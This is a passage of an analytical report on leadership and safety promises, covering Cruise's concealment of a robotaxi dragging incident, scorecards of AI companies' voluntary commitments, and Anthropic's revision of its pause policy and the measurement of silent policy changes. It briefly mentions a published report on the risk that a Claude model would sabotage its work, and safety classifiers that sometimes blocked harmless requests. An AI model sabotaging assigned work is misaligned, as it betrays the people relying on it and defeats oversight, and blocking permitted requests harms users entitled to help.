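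Some of the evidence does concern Cruise's attitude toward government officials. When NHTSA said it would open an investigation, Cruise's government affairs staff prepared to reply that the decision "makes us question the motivations" behind it. The senior vice-president who oversaw those staff had written that a city transport official was "only capable of looking for fault on us".

However, much of the leaders' conduct that Quinn Emanuel criticised was closer to absence than hostility. Senior executives missed important meetings with regulators, and Vogt and the chief operating officer disbanded the crisis team within a day. Three weeks later, Vogt complained of receiving "inconsistent reports as to what was shared".

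Other failures were technical or clerical. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system notified nobody for another four hours. Different people attended each briefing, and two of the four who met the city officials had never seen the full video. Before filing a required follow-up report to NHTSA, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident or the injured woman. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning no news of her condition. The paralegal thought this applied to the whole incident and told NHTSA there were no updates, so the second report, like the first, left out the dragging.

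Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. The firm found it implausible that Cruise would hide the dragging from the DMV while sending the full video to NHTSA, and it cited the frank discussion with the city officials as a sign of good faith. In *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (2024), SFMTA objected to citing the meeting as a sign of good faith and called the firm's report neither accurate nor complete. SFMTA had a point about the meeting, because Cruise's staff confirmed the dragging only after the officials had spotted it.

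In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) argued that Cruise at some point began to intentionally mislead the public, and that the firm's report stated this too mildly. He also noted that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at GM, which was one of the firm's clients. Readers therefore cannot tell whether GM executives had any part in withholding the facts about the crash, or how soon they knew of it.

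### The sanctions, and what became of Cruise

| Date | Body | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Immediate suspension of driverless permits |
| 20 June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

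The DMV cited both the car's behaviour after the collision and Cruise's failure to disclose it as grounds for the suspension. Cruise might therefore have lost its permits even if it had been candid.

The utilities commission, which regulates paid rides, fined Cruise the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, a total of $112,500 (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. According to SFist (2024), the commission turned down the city transport agency's request for an independent investigation and relied on the report that Cruise had paid for. The commission approved the settlement on 20 June (Chiem, 2024, *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash*).

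NHTSA penalized Cruise for the two incomplete written reports. Agency officials signed the settlement on 26 September and announced it four days later (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*).

The criminal case concerned the same omission. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" NHTSA's investigation. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement.

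The admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding on intent. The firm had called its findings provisional, and prosecutors may have seen evidence the firm didn't have. Companies also accept charges to avoid a trial. The prosecutors didn't say in their announcement which employees had the intent, so we can infer little from the admission about Vogt or any other executive.

The three payments total about $2.1 million, and SFist put Cruise's settlement with the injured woman at $8 million. Losing the permits probably did more damage. Within days of the suspension, Cruise stopped all driverless operations, then recalled 950 vehicles. Vogt resigned in November 2023, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce in December. By January 2024, eleven employees with some part in the briefings had left, including much of the senior leadership. In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi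 business, citing the cost and growing competition.

### Whether attitude caused the omission

Senior leaders knew about the dragging but chose not to correct the false account that reporters got. They made this decision themselves, so staff didn't have to infer anything from the leaders' attitude.

Cruise's failure to tell regulators about the dragging is harder to explain. Quinn Emanuel found no order to conceal it from them. When the head of government affairs wanted to start the briefings with a clip that established the Nissan's fault, two subordinates argued for showing more. Staff may have learned from a night of rebutting news stories that their job was to clear Cruise of blame. That would fully qualify as a leadership signal, but it is a guess about what the staff were thinking.

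Leadership sent a clearer signal at about 12:40 p.m., when engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer refused, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The meetings with NHTSA and the DMV were already over, so the refusal could have influenced the written report that afternoon but not what Cruise left out that morning.

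Commercial pressure is the main rival explanation. On 10 August, less than two months before the crash, the state utilities commission had cleared Cruise and its competitor Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour (CPUC, 2023). Cruise wanted to expand further, and the crash brought it more press coverage than any earlier incident. Another company in that position might also have withheld facts.

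But the pressure of that night cannot be the whole explanation. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise reviewed its other crash reports and had to add necessary details to four of them. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries, so Cruise had left things out even when much less was at stake. The omissions could reflect disdain for regulators, or they could result from leaving crash reports to a paralegal.

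The best evidence that leadership mattered comes from Cruise's third report to NHTSA, in November. After speaking to GM, Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, told staff to include the dragging. One of the company's lawyers still thought this unnecessary, because a recall notice would soon disclose it anyway. The lawyer held this view even though the DMV had suspended Cruise's permits a week earlier. Under pressure from GM, Bleich insisted, and Cruise disclosed the dragging. The form and the reporting rule had not changed since October, but Bleich's instruction was new. GM may well have intervened only because of the suspension, in which case legal pressure worked by changing what senior people demanded.

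Waymo would be the natural comparison because it had the same regulators and much the same market. But we would need a similar crash at Waymo to see whether different leaders would have disclosed more, and the investigations of Cruise don't include one. Even without hostility to the rules, inattention and poor coordination could explain much of Cruise's failure to give regulators all the facts.

### How outsiders found out

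The city officials noticed the dragging when they watched the video on the afternoon after the crash. NHTSA later told Cruise that it too had learned of the dragging by watching the video after the meeting. Forbes published the first public report on 6 October, after Aaron Peskin, a city politician, told its reporter that the car had dragged the woman. The DMV, which imposed the most damaging sanction, said in its suspension order that it had learned of the second movement from another government agency, which it did not name.

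The utilities commission took even longer to get the full video. According to CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023), its staff learned from the DMV on 11 October that a longer video might exist, and received it on 19 October.

Officials found the omission because the car had recorded what happened and because several agencies, which had seen or heard different versions, talked to one another, not because anyone spotted it in Cruise's written reports. The nearest equivalent at an AI company would be for more than one outside body to hold the original test logs. SFMTA later urged the utilities commission to set standards for obtaining complete video and audio of crashes, so that officials could check companies' accounts against the recordings.

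## Scoring AI companies against their public promises

The officials who caught Cruise's omission could compare the company's account with a video. Outsiders checking whether AI companies keep their safety promises usually have only what the companies publish, and several groups have used those documents to score the companies.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to search their own models for dangerous behaviour before release, to protect the models from theft and to report publicly on what the models could do. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether they kept these promises.

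*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each. A company got the point if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had kept that part of the promise. Leaks and press reports did not count for or against it. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

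The average score was 53%, although the published conference abstract by Wang and colleagues lists it as 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%).

One indicator covers the part of the seventh commitment in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse of a product. The White House did not define "empowering", so Wang and colleagues gave the point if a company's documents named such a team and indicated that it had adequate resources, authority over risks, or both. They found a Safety and Security Committee in OpenAI's publications but no relevant mention of a trust and safety team, so OpenAI got 0. Only Google and Inflection got the point, because they described safety assessments before launch and teams with the authority to block malicious users.

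Of the 30 indicators, this one comes closest to the question of leadership, because executives decide how much money and authority a team gets. But the scores would have been the same even if OpenAI had had a powerful trust and safety team that it never wrote about, or if Google's executives had regularly overruled theirs.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The average score was 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its detailed results. The difference is due to Palantir, which gets full marks by default in the detailed results because, as far as the researchers knew, it doesn't develop frontier models.

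Among the companies that do build such models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at only 67%. These scores are hard to interpret because a company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping a thief. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

Default points also inflated the best result, an average of 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images. Many companies got full marks there because their models produced neither. Palantir earned half of its 14 points by not making the products that the promises covered. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other actions undercut it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

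The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Westphal and Zajac found a similar difference between early and late adopters of executive pay plans. Both groups of companies had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the extra two months probably don't explain the gap.

However, six of the seven July signatories also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. Those six averaged 74%, while the seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September group's average. One company is weak evidence, but it suggests that being a large AI developer, with staff to write safety documents, may have mattered more than signing early.

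### Tone from the top, on paper

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored AI companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0% to 100%. They read only the frameworks, not system cards or research papers, and scored "may consider" lower than "will". Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%.

Three criteria concern culture. "Tone from the top" covers how firmly a company's leaders commit to managing risk. "Risk culture" covers everyday habits such as training and safety drills, and "speak-up culture" covers whether staff can report problems without retaliation.

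| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Culture overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
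| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got 50% for tone. That put it level with Anthropic, and no company did better. The evidence included a sentence in its framework that xAI "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models", along with warnings about misuse and loss of control.

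Such a sentence proves only that xAI was willing to publish it. The chief executive may not have written or even read it, and it doesn't show what happens to a tester who asks for another week. As Zohar and Polachek noted, almost every company endorses safety in principle.

The rest of xAI's framework gives some reason for doubt. It scored 5% for measures to reduce risk, the lowest of the twelve. On protecting its models from theft, xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". xAI also released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results.

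A promise is more useful to outsiders if someone could show that the company broke it. A failure by xAI to "seriously consider" safety would be hard to prove. Anthropic earned much of its 90% for speak-up culture by promising an anonymous reporting channel, protection from retaliation, and no non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. A former employee could disprove the last promise by producing a contract that contains such terms.

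Tone also has almost no effect on the overall ranking. It makes up a third of the culture score, which is a tenth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. A company that raised its tone score from 10% to 50% by rewriting its opening paragraphs would gain a third of a percentage point overall.

Stelling and colleagues could not check companies' practices, so they note that a company with careful habits but sparse documents may score too low, and one with strong promises but poor follow-through may score too high. A company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. One explanation they suggest is that companies with less capable models face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes ambitious promises easier to make. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came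 third overall.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, draws on more than the companies' own documents. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, including news reports, safety benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered.

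Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains covering 37 indicators in total. Each expert graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades on the US scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B |
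| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

OpenAI's overall grade is a C on the scorecard but a C+ in the text of the results. Its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth, so the text is probably wrong.

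The experts could use press reports, so they sometimes marked a company down for its conduct. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but lowered Meta's grade because the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and, in their view, suppressed dissent in other cases. xAI came second for written culture in the SaferAI study but failed governance here. Missing information may explain some of that difference, since xAI did not answer the survey this time, though it had taken part in earlier editions.

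The Future of Life Institute concluded that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI send reassuring public messages that diverge from how their companies do business and what they want from legislators. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This resembles the gap between the priorities leaders espouse and those they enact, but the assessment covered public conduct rather than what staff hear from their managers. A chief executive could lobby against a safety bill and still give the company's testers all the time they need.

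The institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies report, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful, and that it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe from outside. If leadership signals work mainly through private conversations, as the factory studies suggest, the index will miss much of their effect.

One objection is that the panel is biased. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several of the experts share its concerns. One of these experts, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in a statement on the Future of Life Institute website that companies were now planning to release systems even if it was "demonstrably unsafe to do so". If the panel was equally strict with every company, this would lower all the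 grades without changing their order. Readers can't check whether it was equally strict, because the institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

The choice of indicators may be a bigger problem. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A company could test its models carefully and decline to do either.

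Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt, and that customers can add their own safety controls to such models. That is a reasonable complaint about grades for built-in safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral still has no safety framework after promising at the Seoul summit to publish one.

### Two missing system cards

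Some promises are easy to check. The sixth White House commitment was to report publicly on models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests, so anyone can compare a model's release date with the date of its system card.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. The company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate one.

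Google and OpenAI did not dispute the dates, but they disagreed with their critics about what they had promised, and the wording was ambiguous. According to Wang and colleagues, the commitments both companies signed covered models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 as one example of that frontier. The promise covered GPT-4.1, a better model than GPT-4, if "current" meant July 2023, but not if it meant the day GPT-4.1 was released, because stronger models were already on sale by then.

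That wording makes no exception for experiments, so it gives Google's reply less support. The reply resembles the question Dunne, the imaginary chief executive, asked the policy team about whether a "preview" counted as a release.

A yes-or-no score can easily miss differences in reporting between a company's models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for reporting safety evaluations because it had published a system card for o1, its flagship model at the end of 2024. Less than four months into 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

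The absence of these documents also doesn't show who decided to go ahead without them. The cause could have been an impatient executive, a cautious lawyer or a shortage of people to write up the tests.

### Why companies score differently

A company's rank depends heavily on what the scorers count. Stelling and colleagues, who scored only the frameworks, put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%). AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers other safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Because the two rankings conflict, a researcher would have to decide which company was ahead before using leadership to explain the difference between them.

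None of these studies tested whether executives' attitudes, measured separately from the company's public record, predicted the scores. The companies also differ in size, products, legal exposure and how close they are to the frontier, all of which affect how much they publish. Scoring many companies over several years, including some that changed chief executives, would be more informative, but only if the criteria stayed the same.

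Scoring companies may also change how they behave. The Future of Life Institute says it wants the index to create "reputational pressure", and its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. The easiest way for a company to respond to that pressure is to publish more. If it answered the survey and posted its whistleblowing policy online, its grade could rise even if it had not run another test or delayed a launch.

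## Anthropic's pause commitment and the measurement of unannounced policy changes

Scores like these compare a company's conduct with its current promises, so a company can avoid a breach by rewriting a promise it finds too burdensome. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped what Futurism called its core safety commitment, a 2023 promise to stop training and releasing models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards.

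### What Anthropic had promised

In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Zhu quotes, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build more capable models faster than it could protect them. It sorted the protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the default. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons needed ASL-3, which meant stronger barriers to misuse and theft. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined.

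By May 2025 the promise had become more detailed. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve simpler interim measures that gave the same assurance. If no such measures would work, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the model's weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

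A footnote in the policy said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. According to GovAI, the 2023 version had a much narrower exception, for an "extreme emergency". The pause commitment was therefore never unconditional, though few people outside the company seem to have read it as conditional.

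### What replaced it

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop theft by governments became a recommendation to the industry.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. It defines such a model, roughly, as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until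 it matches them. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor. Like any company, Anthropic is also free to pause whenever it sees fit, which it stated in an April 2026 addition.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. It describes these goals as public but "not hard commitments".

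Amodei and the board approved the new version unanimously, according to Slashdot's summary of a report in TIME. Any pause would have required an order from both Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

### Why Anthropic's leaders changed it

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic also cited an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of telling when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. Longer studies gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available.

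Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the change was mainly about fixing design flaws, and that the lack of regulation was not new. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would cross the next set of thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the required defences in that time without pausing, potentially for years, and thought such a pause would be a bad idea if other companies carried on.

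During testing, the prospect of a pause also made Karnofsky feel "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. If he is right about the pressure, a severe penalty can make a safety rule less reliable, because the people who run the test know the consequences of a bad result.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of being able to do an entry-level researcher's job. It acknowledged that this capability was becoming difficult to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. Two weeks later, its new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. The rewrite had been under way for a year, so the timing is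 weak evidence that the model prompted the change. But outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic replaced the threshold because it was badly designed or because a model was about to cross it.

Competition is a strong explanation for the rewrite. As Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They based this on the demands of investors and suppliers of computing power, not on knowledge of any particular chief executive.

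Karnofsky's account also gives some support to the leadership explanation. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, and began to push for the change in February. He had always thought of the policy as a first draft, whereas some of his colleagues thought it bound the company. Someone who shared those colleagues' view might have revised it less, or later. The change still took a year, which suggests that one person's opinion was not enough.

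### A broken promise, or an honest revision

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that people had relied on Anthropic's pause commitment and that breaking it would make AI companies harder to trust. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an earlier exchange in which a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Another critic, Oliver Habryka, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them in advance.

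Hubinger defends himself by saying that he had described where the lines were and had not promised that Anthropic would never move them. That is a fair reading of the policy's amendment clause, but a strange way to reassure someone who asks whether a company will stop. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

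GovAI thought Anthropic had three options if it could not build the safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and later invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. GovAI preferred the third option, although it was at first rather negative about the change. Mowshowitz also thought that breaking the commitment openly was better than breaking it silently later, and Habryka called the old policy unworkable. The disagreement is narrower than the headlines suggested, because many critics accept that the promise had to be dropped and object that Anthropic had let people believe in it.

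The case for an open revision depends on the assumption that Anthropic would not have paused anyway. Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier company would slow down much because of a policy like this. He may well be right, but if the people who decide whether to pause share his belief, they help to make it true. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything like the Risk Reports in return.

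### When Anthropic applied the policy, and when it fell short

Anthropic had followed the old policy when doing so was burdensome. In May 2025 it switched on ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Engineers had to build them into every product and keep them cheap to run. The classifiers sometimes blocked harmless requests, so other staff had to deal with annoyed customers and decide who deserved an exemption. Anthropic called the costs "reasonable". They were certainly much lower than the cost of a pause, so this episode shows that Anthropic would accept moderate costs to keep its policy but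 gives little evidence about whether it would accept very large ones.

Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have blocked misuse so well without the policy. He attributes most of the policy's force to everyone in the company knowing that the goal was public and had leadership's support, so anyone who got in the way could expect friction. He thinks embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews are still a strong incentive without the threat of a pause. As an insider, he describes a written rule and a leadership signal working together, but he also designed the policy's replacement, which depends on those incentives, so he has a reason to think well of them.

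In the same month, Anthropic made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people it had to stop. On 14 May, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, including any employee who could request access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic published the edit and argued that theft by employees did not add much to the risks that ASL-3 was meant to address.

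Anthropic has also reported breaches of its own. In October 2024 it listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the policy:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days late.
- It changed the tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step.
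- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy specified.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It deserves some credit for disclosing them voluntarily, since an outsider could hardly have discovered that a test was three days late. But it then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replaced the fixed safety margin with a looser requirement. It explained the longer interval, plausibly, by saying that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests. The change also meant that an evaluation finished three days late under the old rule would now meet the deadline by almost three months.

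### How to count a silent revision

Anthropic announced the end of its pause commitment, so people could argue about it, but other changes are easier to miss. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objected that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define warning-sign tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, and that the later policy did not include them. Anthropic had recorded its decision to drop this commitment in its March 2025 changelog, under the heading "Iterative Commitment". Whether the change was quiet depends on whether readers could reasonably be expected to notice that entry.

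To measure unannounced policy changes, Zhu collected every public version he could find of twelve companies' safety frameworks, along with each company's own account of what it had changed. Seven of the companies had published more than one version, and he traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

In this study, a commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, however weakly. A change to a commitment is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strongly the company is bound, what it will disclose, or what must happen as a result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence at the same strength is not.

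For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the company's account alone:

- **Announced:** the reader would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Meta wrote in its changelog that its rule for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partially announced:** the reader would know the topic but not the direction or substance. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so every twelve. It described this as adjusting the "update cadence".
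- **Silent:** the reader would learn nothing. OpenAI had promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. It reduced this to an optional clause on third-party evaluation, which none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions.

Zhu calculated two rates from these counts:

Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

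Suppose Dunne, the imaginary chief executive from the "release" example, publishes a new framework with eight material changes. The changelog explains three properly, mentions only the topic of three more, and omits two. The strict rate is (2 + 3) ÷ 8, or 62.5%, and the lenient rate is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%.

The result depends on how finely the researcher divides the text. If the researcher splits one of Dunne's two silent changes into three separate promises, there are ten material changes, four of them silent. The strict rate rises to 70% and the lenient rate to 40%, even though Dunne's company has published the same documents.

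### What Zhu found

Companies published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. Of the 392 material changes in those eight, 252 (64%) were silent by the strict standard and 118 (30%) by the lenient one.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Existing promises weakened, as a share of those changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
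| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu left them out of both rates, so a company that explains only a little gets a bad score that it would have avoided by explaining nothing. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be 71% and the lenient rate 43%.

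Anthropic, at the other extreme, is the only one of the companies to publish redlines, which mark every edit. It has published them for five of its seven revisions. Redlines can be more informative than a summary. Anthropic described version 3.1 as two clarifications that did not significantly change the policy's substance, plus smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu found five material changes in it, four of which weakened a commitment. The redline marked all five, but Anthropic's written summaries omitted or gave only the topic of two of them.

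Anthropic did not publish a redline showing the changes in version 3.0, the largest revision of its safety policy. It explained at length why it was dropping its pause commitment, so Zhu counted that change as announced. But it never mentioned dropping its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, which had contained only the ability to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks.

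According to Zhu, Anthropic had already changed the pause commitment once without notice. In October 2024 it replaced the original sentence with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". In the changelog, it wrote that it was "maintaining" its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's description has some merit, since the policy still required a pause in training in some circumstances as late as 2025. But someone who read only the changelog would not have known that the promise had become weaker.

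Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, so it is not the share of all edits that weakened the frameworks. Zhu also counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakening. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%.

By the strict standard, 70% of the changes that weakened companies' promises were unannounced, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened them.

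### How far to trust the figures

Claude models did the first round of coding, which Zhu reviewed, and also ran the reliability checks. No other human coded the commitments independently, and Zhu wrote the rules and had a hypothesis to test. Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the companies being scored, which is another reason to want a second human coder.

The coders agreed almost perfectly about which changes were material, but less well about whether a company had announced them. On a sample of the harder cases, two Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60 for agreement with Zhu's final codes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions.

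Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partially announced, but the line between partially announced and silent also shifted. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate therefore looks fairly stable, but the lenient rate could change again with a different reader.

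Zhu also counted by section of the document instead of by commitment, treating a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49%. Nobody has done the same for documents such as bank regulations or hospital protocols, so there is no way to tell whether AI companies are unusually bad at announcing policy changes.

### Decoupling or simple oversight

Staff who describe a revision by theme may miss individual sentences, but they should miss both kinds of change about equally often. The gap between 70% and 52% therefore fits decoupling better than accidental omission.

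The evidence is weaker than those two figures suggest. By the lenient standard, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, and that difference could easily be due to chance. So companies mentioned the topic about as often when they weakened a promise as when they strengthened one, but they were less likely to make the direction of the change clear. They were vague about weakened promises more than they concealed them, although vagueness can also keep readers from noticing a change.

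Much of the gap also comes from one company. Google DeepMind fully announced none of its 23 weakenings but 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without Google DeepMind, the strict figures are 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings. The gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, which is some evidence of a pattern, but four of those seven contain no more than four strengthenings each. In Anthropic's version 3.0, the two rates are 77% and 75%.

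Zhu does not claim that anyone intended to mislead. The people who write changelogs may simply be proud of the new parts. A silent revision is also hard to trace to a chief executive. The decision to drop the pause is easier to trace to Anthropic's leaders, who made it publicly.

Silent revisions make auditing harder, whatever the motive. Zhu points out that an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every silent change as the new baseline. Laws in California and the European Union require companies to explain revisions but not to list each changed commitment. To check whether a company had kept its promises, an auditor would have to compare the old versions with the new one line by line.

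## OpenAI, 2023 to 2025: promised computing power, testing time and board review

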